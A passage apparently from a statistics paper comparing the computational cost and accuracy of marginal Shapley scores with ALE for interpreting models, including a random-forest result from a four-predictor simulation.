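With these changes, marginal Shapley scores could require perhaps ten or twenty times as much computation as ALE, rather than hundreds of times as much, and even less for trees. Their accuracy would not improve, because a faster algorithm still uses the model's predictions at unrealistic combinations of predictor values. For the forest in the four-predictor simulation, even an exact calculation of the marginal Shapley scores would probably have ranked X3 above X2.
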